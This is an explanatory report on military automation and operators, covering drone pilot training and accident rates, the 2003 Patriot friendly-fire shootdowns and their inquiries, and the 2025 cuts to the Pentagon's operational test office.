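The Army's operators then get too little practice. Of 104 units with the Shadow, a smaller drone, 86 did not fly their minimum hours. Some home bases lack suitable airspace or weather, and a new graduate may not fly for months. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the Army could still waive experience requirements for the instructor course. The Army loses operators when they become master sergeants, because they move into a non-flying specialty. It also has trouble persuading operators to re-enlist, and by 2017 it was offering $45,000 for five more years.

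### Automatic landing and accident rates

In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of weapons buying, publicly criticized the Air Force for letting pilots land Predators when the Army used software to land its drones. According to Pentagon figures reported by the government technology magazine GCN (2009), the Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in serious accidents. Officials attributed 36 percent of these losses to human error, and 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing.

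Fifteen percent of the 65 lost Predators is about ten aircraft, so even a perfect landing system would have saved only about that many. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young expected a 25 percent reduction from automatic landing and better ground stations together. A Pentagon spokesman clarified that many of the human errors stemmed from problems with the ground station, and said he had no Army data for comparison.

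Air & Space Forces Magazine defended the Air Force. No automatic landing system was available for the Predator at the time, and the one on the Global Hawk, a much larger unarmed drone, was too heavy. The Air Force had also been under orders to get as many drones to the wars as possible. It had already dealt with signal delay, a major cause of landing accidents, by leaving landings to crews overseas.

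Colonel Robert Herz, who studied the accidents for a doctorate, blamed human error for 71 percent of Predator accidents from 2003 to 2006. He told the Associated Press that the Air Force had rushed pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The gap between 36 and 71 percent is partly due to the different periods covered, and probably also to different definitions of pilot error.

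Accident rates are a better comparison than totals because they account for how much each fleet flew. The Army figures below come from C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018), and the Air Force figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. The Army rates and the Air Force's flight hours are calculated from the other numbers.

| Fleet | Landing | Accidents | Flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
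|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army Gray Eagle, 2011 | Automatic | 2, including less serious ones | 54,735 | 3.7 |
| Army Gray Eagle, 2012 | Automatic | 5, including less serious ones | 48,692 | 10.3 |
| Air Force Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, about 2011 | Manual, except Global Hawk | 13, most serious class only | About 342,000 | 3.8 |

These figures are not enough to tell whether automatic landing made the Army's fleet safer or less safe. The Army's count includes minor accidents, and three more accidents nearly tripled its rate. Engine trouble, which automatic landing can't prevent, seems to have caused several of the Gray Eagle's later crashes in the United States. The Gray Eagle's yearly total reached 15 in 2016, but C4ISRNET gives no flight hours for that year. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that the accident rates of both the Gray Eagle and the Shadow rose between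 2019 and 2021.

A fleet's age also affects its accident rate, which usually falls as the fleet builds up hours. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, criticize an earlier comparison of the Predator's 14.2 accidents per 100,000 hours with the A-10 attack aircraft's 1.6. By then the A-10 had flown more than 3.7 million hours and the Predator fewer than 150,000. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force officer later put the Predator's rate at 6.6 and falling. The services also operated different sizes of drone and investigated accidents differently, so the researchers Adams (2005) interviewed analysed each service separately. A fair test of automatic landing would count landing accidents per landing, since a drone that stays up for 20 hours lands only once.

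### The Air Force changes its rules

Congress provided $15 million in its 2017 defence legislation to add automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper. The Air Force planned to learn from the Army, which had the feature from the same manufacturer. Besides improving safety, the feature would let the Air Force spend less on landing training, send fewer people overseas and divert a Reaper to an airfield that had no landing crew. In *Consolidating the Revolution*, Deptula (2017), a retired Air Force general who had been in charge of its intelligence and surveillance, also recommended automatic landing to reduce the number of people each drone needs.

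The Air Force opened drone flying to enlisted personnel more cautiously. A Senate committee had asked it in 2003 to train warrant officers as drone pilots. In December 2015, Air Force Secretary Deborah James ordered the service to train enlisted pilots, but only for the Global Hawk, which crews control with a keyboard and mouse. Four people began the course in October 2016, and three graduated the following spring after the same training as officers. Each took a place that an officer would have filled, so the change did not ease the pilot shortage.

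Air Force leaders justified the change by praising the talent of enlisted airmen. Matwick found this disingenuous. In his view the service wanted cheaper pilots and was admitting that drones take less skill to fly. If both groups finish the same course with the same qualifications, he argued, the Air Force can't justify the expense of officers.

### Pilot culture or the demands of the job

The Air Force had two separate requirements, experience in crewed aircraft and an officer's rank, and the evidence differs for each.

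Requiring experienced pilots made some practical sense in the early years. Landing a Predator by hand was difficult, and the Army too gave landings to more senior people until software took over. The Air Force also wanted pilots who could fly among civilian aircraft, while the Army's Gray Eagles stayed almost entirely in war zones or restricted airspace. That need justifies instrument training, which the separate drone course provides, but not years in a fighter. Graduates of that course have flown combat missions since 2009. In 2016 the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton found that the Air Force had still not formally established which skills a drone pilot needs, and had relied on surveys and conferences of people already in the job.

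Requiring pilots to be officers is harder to justify by the demands of flying. Charles Lyon, then an Air Force brigadier general, gave a candid reason for keeping the standard high: "if anyone can fly a Predator then anyone can fly UAVs". He warned that if other services could use anyone, the Air Force would give up its authority over what happens in the air. This concern about rival services would apply however easy the aircraft was to fly.

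A service can reasonably want an officer to decide when to fire. The Army meets that need by putting an officer in charge of the operator, who can be enlisted. The evidence that enlisted operators can do the job is incomplete, because the three enlisted Air Force graduates trained for an unarmed aircraft and many Army units fly little. Still, culture and competition between the services explain the Air Force's officer rule better than the difficulty of the work does.

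Byrnes describes the same attitude towards software. Captain Brandon Magnuson, a drone pilot and programmer, wrote a program that calculated turns and timing for an attack. Some leaders feared that with enough such help the job would no longer be "flying". They also objected, reasonably, that only Magnuson could maintain the program, so he found a company to take over the work. The project stalled anyway, as did a tool he had designed to reduce civilian casualties by pairing sensors.

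### Why experienced crews left

Between 2009 and 2011, researchers from the Air Force's School of Aerospace Medicine surveyed more than 800 drone crew members. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots described high operational stress, as did 41 percent of sensor operators and 39 percent of intelligence coordinators. Crew members blamed long hours, changing shifts, too few people and the monotony of watching video more often than they blamed combat. The Global Hawk results support this explanation, because its crews fire no weapons, yet 44 percent of its pilots and 48 percent of its sensor operators reported high stress.

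Byrnes, an Air Force captain who had worked with Magnuson, surveyed 114 pilots and sensor operators a few years later to find out why so many were leaving. He identified three causes:

- overwork, which made up only a third of the reasons
- a service culture that favoured traditional flying
- the reluctance of leaders to support crews' own efforts to improve their situation

Nearly 70 percent of the pilots planned to leave. The Air Force badly needed instructors at its drone school at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, but only 46 percent of the pilots said they would accept an order to move there, and 29 percent said they would quit the service instead.

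Byrnes had no comparison group from other aircraft, and he acknowledges that some answers were emotional. He also offers other explanations for what his respondents saw as prejudice. For example, fighter pilots often commanded drone squadrons, but few drone pilots were senior enough to do so, and the first F-22 commanders had also come from other aircraft. The crews' complaint about promotion had become partly outdated. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2019) found that since 2013 drone pilots had been promoted at about the same rate as other pilots, which officials credited to the separate career. But in one 2014 selection for residential staff schooling, 7.5 percent of eligible drone pilots won places, compared with 24.1 percent of fighter pilots.

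The departures reduced the force. Washuk (2016), in *Grounding the RPA Force*, counts 1,366 drone operators in 2014, about 85 percent of the number needed, and 1,000 a year later, about 62 percent. Many worked 13-hour shifts, six days a week.

Replacing veteran pilots was difficult because the combat squadrons and the school needed the same experienced people. In March 2015 the Holloman training squadrons had 63 percent of their planned staff. GAO sampled the records of seven drone units and found that only 35 percent of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2016 the school raised its output by 60 percent by overworking its instructors, putting two students on some flights and moving a third of the flights to simulators. The wing commander called the pace unsustainable. The new pilots had spent less time in control of a real aircraft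 than the veterans they replaced.

### The dispute over time away from combat

In 2015 the Air Force reviewed morale among Predator and Reaper crews. According to Schmitt's *Flipping the Script*, the review found that continuous combat operations hurt morale most, because crews never had a break for training or family life. The Pentagon cut round-the-clock drone missions from 65 to 60, and the Air Force later offered bonuses of $35,000 a year. It also promised regular periods away from combat, known as "dwell", by 2024.

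The first protected break for a drone squadron began on October 1, 2020, and lasted 60 days. With four squadrons taking turns, each got about a third of a month away for every month of combat. The Pentagon's goal for units that deploy overseas is three months away for every month deployed. Schmitt, an experienced Reaper pilot, calculates that a fighter squadron gets at least 18 months to train before a six-month deployment, while a Reaper squadron gets two months.

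The main argument against giving drone crews the same ratio is that they already go home every day. The Pentagon's rule exists partly to limit separation from home, and other units, such as special forces, are also overstretched. Schmitt answers that the break matters for combat performance as well as welfare. He writes that before the breaks began, qualified crews did not train again until they became instructors. They had to fit training, paperwork and mission planning around combat shifts. The argument is plausible, but his evidence that divided attention harms performance comes mostly from research on other kinds of work. He concedes that nobody has measured how much time drone crews need.

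More rest also requires more people. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators and was not tracking its overall progress towards the 2024 goal.

In 2026 the Air Force was short of 2,407 pilots and expected to graduate 1,500 new ones that fiscal year, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force on track to graduate 1,500 new pilots this fiscal year*. Those figures cover the whole service, so they don't show whether drone squadrons have enough crews. Stassis (2026), in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*, reports that the Reaper fleet had shrunk by more than half since 2022, to about 135 aircraft in May 2026, after losses in the war with Iran. General Atomics has closed the production line and would need two to three years to restart it. The Air Force is hurrying to buy a cheaper, more expendable successor,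 according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*. Fewer Reapers could mean more rest for crews, but only if commanders also request fewer missions and the Air Force doesn't cut crews too.

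## The Patriot missile system and the aircraft it shot down in 2003

A drone crew may watch a house for hours before firing, but a Patriot missile crew can have less than a minute, and a computer does most of the identifying. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the U.S. Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, which arc high and fall on their targets at great speed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged this defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none caused any damage. But they also shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

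A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a small crew watches "tracks", the symbols for objects the radar has detected. A battalion command post supervises several batteries and compares their reports.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry, the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query, received no reply and fired. Their missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

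The software classified objects partly by their flight path. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so the criteria were very broad, and a jet descending towards its own airfield met them. The RAF investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have prevented the mistake. A ground unit sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes into its equipment. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode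 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft without working IFF.

The communications equipment for the crew in the van was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The investigators believed that a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The rules of engagement let a battery defend itself against an anti-radiation missile without asking permission, and nobody outside the van authorised the shot.

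The RAF investigators estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported slightly less and said the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who later studied both shootdowns, put the time at under ten seconds. The RAF's figure deserves more weight because its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley may have counted only the last step of the decision. A short delay could have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it once its flight path changed.

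### The F-16 and the Navy jet

Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar, believing that the radar had targeted the F-16. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news story. The Defense Science Board counted this as a third case of friendly fire involving Patriot.

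By then commanders had improvised a safeguard, apparently because they wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, but ordered crews to put their launchers on standby. The system could then fire only after someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On April 2 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the conclusions of U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, about the next few seconds. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command post agreed. A second battery, closer to the front, then also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone more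 confident, but they were weaker evidence than they seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and the same source of error could have misled them both.

The tactical director, who was running the engagement from the command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so the order removed the last obstacle to a launch, and the battery fired two missiles. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. White's father said that his son saw the launches and tried to evade, but that the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds.

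Central Command found that the command post had broken the procedures for making launchers ready, but its public summary gave no details. It also concluded that operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile, without explaining how. Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference created a track where there was no missile. The PAC-3, the type of interceptor the battery fired, carries its own seeker, which searched the area for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. On this account, the crew may never have known that they had fired at an aircraft, and an IFF check on the false track would have received no reply. Hawley had read the classified inquiry reports, which makes his version more credible, but outsiders cannot check it against them.

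### A worked example of false alarms

Even when software is very accurate, many of its alarms will be false if friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missile engagements. If, hypothetically, the software recognised every hostile missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise 4.1 false alarms (41,000 ÷ 10,000) and nine true ones. False alarms would then be 31 percent of the total (4.1 ÷ 13.1).

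In general, the share of alarms that are false is

F × p ÷ (F × p + H × d)

where F is the number of friendly flights, p the chance of mistaking one for a missile, H the number of hostile missiles and d the chance of recognising one. The table keeps F at 41,000, H at 9 and d at 1, and varies the invented error rate.

| Invented error rate (p) | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
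|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 flights | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 41 | 9 | 82% |

If an enemy fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the middle row's share would fall below half a percent, and crews would be right to trust the screen. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq.

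American units shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. In the example, that would correspond to about one error in 20,500 flights. The comparison is loose because the 11 engagements exclude false alarms on which crews held their fire. Riggs (2004), in the television investigation *Blue On Blue*, asked whether chronic faults had contributed to White's death. In an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Riggs recalled operators staring at their screens in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" False tracks were therefore probably more common than the two shootdowns suggest. But many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a battery, and others probably passed several. The example shows why crews should have expected false alarms, but it doesn't establish how often the software was wrong.

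### How operators became supervisors

Anti-aircraft gunners used to fire at whatever threatened them. The Army began introducing computers to manage air defence in the late 1950s, and later computers recommended which unit should attack which target. Patriot put some of that decision-making into the weapon itself. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how operators stopped fighting one target at a time and began overseeing a computer that managed many.

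Hawley had served as an air defence officer and had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. An engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley calls the software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

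In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for people to carry out each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was proud of the results and, Hawley writes, began to trust that mode too much. But congressional auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to the reposted NBC story. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

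In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army not to rely on the automatic mode. He says officials ignored his advice. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley concedes that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors people will make far better than how many they will make or when. He has an obvious interest in showing that his warning was right, but the Defense Science Board, which had no earlier warning to defend, also concluded that operators needed more control over engagements.

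In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think it unreasonable to ask this of anyone. Watching for hours while nothing happens is hard mental work. In automatic mode, operators also had few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions. The standby order added one, but it applied to the whole weapon, so the tactical director could not use it to reject an individual doubtful track.

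### Drills and junior crews

The Army taught crews to fight an air battle as a fixed series of steps, much as it taught them to pack up and move a battery. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. The RAF investigators found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but that it had not focused on identifying false alarms or on threats specific to Iraq.

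Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long people took to qualify for similar work:

- A U.S. Patriot officer could qualify in about eight months, half of it in a course and half on the job.
- A U.S. enlisted operator could qualify in about nine months, but more than half of the initial course covered maintenance.
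- An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, including time in junior posts.
- An American air traffic controller handling aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months.

The researchers also cite estimates that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work. The comparison shows that two organisations with similar jobs thought eight or nine months far too short. It cannot show how many mistakes longer training would prevent, because the researchers give no error rates for Israeli crews, and they do not claim that Israel had found the right length.

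Personnel policy made the problem worse. After the 1991 war, Hawley writes, the Army used less experienced crews and cut their training. It tended to assign inexperienced people to key positions in the van and the command post, and moved them on before they became truly proficient. Hawley and his colleagues suggested copying Army aviation, where warrant officers can spend a career flying while commissioned officers move on to staff and command posts. They doubted that the Army's personnel system would allow the long apprenticeship this requires.

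Hawley concluded from this experience that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system". An operator's veto matters only if the operator notices that something is wrong, has reason to doubt the computer, and knows how to stop it in time. A novice who has learned to trust every classification will approve whatever the computer proposes.

The claim fits the Tornado well. The battery's crew launched the missile themselves, but they had little information except the computer's classification and no training that would have led them to question it. The claim fits the Navy jet less well, because the battery would not have fired without an order from the tactical director, who did not intend the automatic launch that the order set off. Better training might have prevented the order by teaching the director what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Yet Hawley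 admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of supervision, which suggests that training alone would not make the veto reliable.

### Why twenty years of human-factors work missed the problem

MANPRINT (Manpower and Personnel Integration), the Army's version of human systems integration, was meant to prevent this kind of failure. The programme began in the mid-1980s, a few years after Patriot entered service. When an Army colonel asked how MANPRINT's specialists could have missed the problems for 20 years, Hawley reviewed their assessments and test reports.

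He found that the specialists had kept studying Patriot as if people still operated it by hand, even as engineers added automation. They checked the controls, displays and symbols, and surveyed and interviewed experienced users. Such users can describe an awkward button, but they may not know enough about a new automated function to predict how it will change their job. The specialists' reports never mentioned the Vincennes or the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, although both had prompted wide discussion of how people supervise complex machines.

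The programme's structure also hid the problem. Separate groups handled design, staffing, training and safety, and no single group was responsible for the central difficulty, that more automation required more expert operators. Army testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the weapon's own performance.

Trials before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers assumed that operators would make up for this, but nobody tested whether they could. When human errors appeared in tests, officials usually called them training problems to fix later, and most were never fixed. Crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

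Hawley's criticism is more convincing because it includes his own profession. He also blames the manufacturer, the Army's buyers and its testers. A sceptic might discount his remedies somewhat because they would give human-factors specialists more influence, but leaving the assumption about operators untested was clearly a failure, regardless of his interests.

### What the inquiries found, and whether anyone was punished

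American and British investigators agreed that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, but the British found more to criticise. Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed IFF for the misidentification, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF listed the IFF failure as one of eight contributory factors. Five of the others concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation from headquarters, and IFF procedures. The RAF also found that British planners had not taken account of the Patriot batteries' positions when choosing the route home, and that British instructions for flying without IFF were misleading. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

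The Defense Science Board agreed with Central Command that IFF had performed badly, but treated this as a long-standing weakness of the whole force. Mode 4 had often failed in training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share information nearly as well as planners assumed. Its report covered all three friendly-fire incidents and recommended changes to software, displays and training, but did not assign fault to any individual.

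Nobody was charged or disciplined over the Tornado, and Central Command found no negligence. In the case of the Navy jet, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to abort the missiles after launch. He thought this was hindsight bias, judging a decision by what became clear only afterwards. If White's father was right about the timing, the director had only seconds to doubt the track and stop the missiles. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". A reprimand can be an administrative measure in the Army, so her statement does not entirely rule one out, but Hawley does not say that the director received one.

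The people best placed to prevent the shootdowns included the programmers who had earlier written the broad criteria, the officials who had accepted the test results, and the commanders who had approved the training. The published findings criticised much of this work but did not name those responsible or report any penalty for them.

### The moral crumple zone and the Vincennes

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, a human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame.

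The Patriot crews had the limited control that Elish describes, but they did not take most of the blame. Investigators cleared the Tornado battery's crew and criticised the equipment, the rules and the training. The proposed reprimand comes closest to a crumple zone, because it would have punished the person nearest the launch for failing to correct a chain of events that others had set up. If the Army dropped it, as seems likely, the case shows that people higher up do not automatically answer for a failure when the operator is spared.

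On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, which the crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter. An operator had picked up a military IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport, and crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship when the ship's Aegis data showed it climbing.

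The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread correct information. That conclusion protected the machine's reputation and damaged the crew's, much as Elish would predict. But the inquiry also recommended better displays, because operators had to read the altitude as a number on a small screen and could not easily see whether it was rising or falling. The captain, Will Rogers, had far more control than a Patriot crew in a van, since he commanded the ship and personally authorised the missiles. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his period in command.

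### Army and Navy practice

The Navy spent more than ten years studying how people make decisions under pressure after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) summarises its conclusions. Operators need deep technical and tactical knowledge to understand what is happening around them, and better equipment cannot replace that knowledge. Their training should cover ambiguous situations as well as routine drills, and whole teams should train together. The Army could have applied these lessons to Patriot before 2003.

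Aegis also gives its crews more ways to limit the automation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that a ship's captain can choose among several modes and approve rules for which kinds of track the system may engage. A Patriot crew's choice was mostly all or nothing. A cruiser's combat information centre also has many specialists, while Patriot relied on a very small crew in a van.

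Despite these advantages, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an enemy over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, and shot it down. Its strike group was under constant threat from missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, but Navy officials called the loss preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser nearly shot down a second F/A-18. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes the Navy as saying it had taken "appropriate accountability actions", a phrase that does not reveal who was penalised or how.

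### Reforms after 2003

The quickest change in Iraq came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission to fire, so this nearly took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

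In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to merge by about 2015 into a newer system, MEADS, with better links to other air defences, but the Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS.

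The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, teaching them to question the computer's classifications. It also tried out a larger command centre, similar to the Navy's, because two people in a van could no longer do the job. In 2006 a unit tested this centre along with new software. Hawley's team watched the unit complete its training events without reaching the required skill, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Testers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, but those who requested its release mostly ignored this finding.

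One reason was that the evaluators could make a programme manager produce a plan to fix faulty equipment, but could not make the Army's training command fix a course. By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. But it had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still moved on too soon. When a test departed from its script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had destroyed the two aircraft in 2003.

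## Cuts to the Pentagon's test office, and operators in the uncrewed fighter programme

Before the Army sent Patriot to war in 2003, nobody tested whether its crews would catch the system's mistakes. The Pentagon's office for this kind of problem, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether new weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian staff to 30. Over the same period the Air Force involved operators unusually early in its uncrewed fighter programme, having them fly prototypes while engineers were still developing the software.

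### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

The armed services run most operational tests. DOT&E reviews their plans and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. It also oversees live-fire tests, which measure how much damage a weapon does and how well its crew would survive a hit.

Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 in favour, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. A service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has strong reasons to want it to pass its tests. The director therefore reports outside the services, and the Senate must approve the president's choice for the post, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

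Independent testing does not guarantee that anyone will fix the faults it finds. The office had existed for twenty years when Patriot crews shot down the Tornado and the Navy jet. But its reports document which faults officials knew about, and investigators need that evidence to examine more than the crew's actions.

### The size of the cut

Hegseth ordered the cut on May 27 in *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page Department of Defense memorandum. It limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to get a layoff notice within seven days. The order also ended contractor support within a week and put Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, in charge. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the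 delivery of weapons, and promised to save more than $300 million a year.

Officials agree that the cut left 30 civilians in the office, but not on how many worked there before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that a GAO audit found 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's earlier count of 82 civilians. The office therefore lost between 52 and 76 civilians, or 63 to 72 percent. By comparison, about 14 percent of the Pentagon's overall civilian workforce left within a year, according to Defense One (2026).

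A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) starts from a lower total, 89 posts, but shows which teams lost posts and that some were later restored. The totals are sums of the table's rows.

| Team | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
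| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Two-thirds of the 15 restored posts went to the space and cyber teams. The land warfare team, which had been the largest, got back only one of the 15 posts it had lost.

The promised saving of $300 million comes to about $3.1 million for each of the 96 authorised posts that Hegseth abolished, so most of it would have to come from contractors and other spending, not staff pay. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking him for the calculation.

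The office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, may also have helped to trigger the cut, according to unnamed sources cited in Albon (2025), *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*. The memorandum doesn't mention Golden Dome.

### The arguments for and against

In a video reported by DefenseScoop, Hegseth defended the change by saying it would mean "that warfighters get what they need faster." Quade made a fuller case in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Manufacturers, development engineers and operational testers have traditionally worked separately. Quade wants them to combine their tests and share data, so that they find faults while these are still cheap to fix.

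This is a reasonable aim, and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In an earlier audit, GAO had criticised Pentagon policies for not bringing testers in early enough. But testers can join more programmes earlier only if there are enough of them and they understand the technology. Quade's report acknowledges that testing complex weapons takes deep and broad expertise, and his office had just lost much of that expertise.

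The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cut saves and will endanger troops. In October 2025 Warren and Norcross warned that the cut put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). That figure is the amount of spending that would get less scrutiny, not the Pentagon's likely loss. Congress later used the 2026 defence act to require the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

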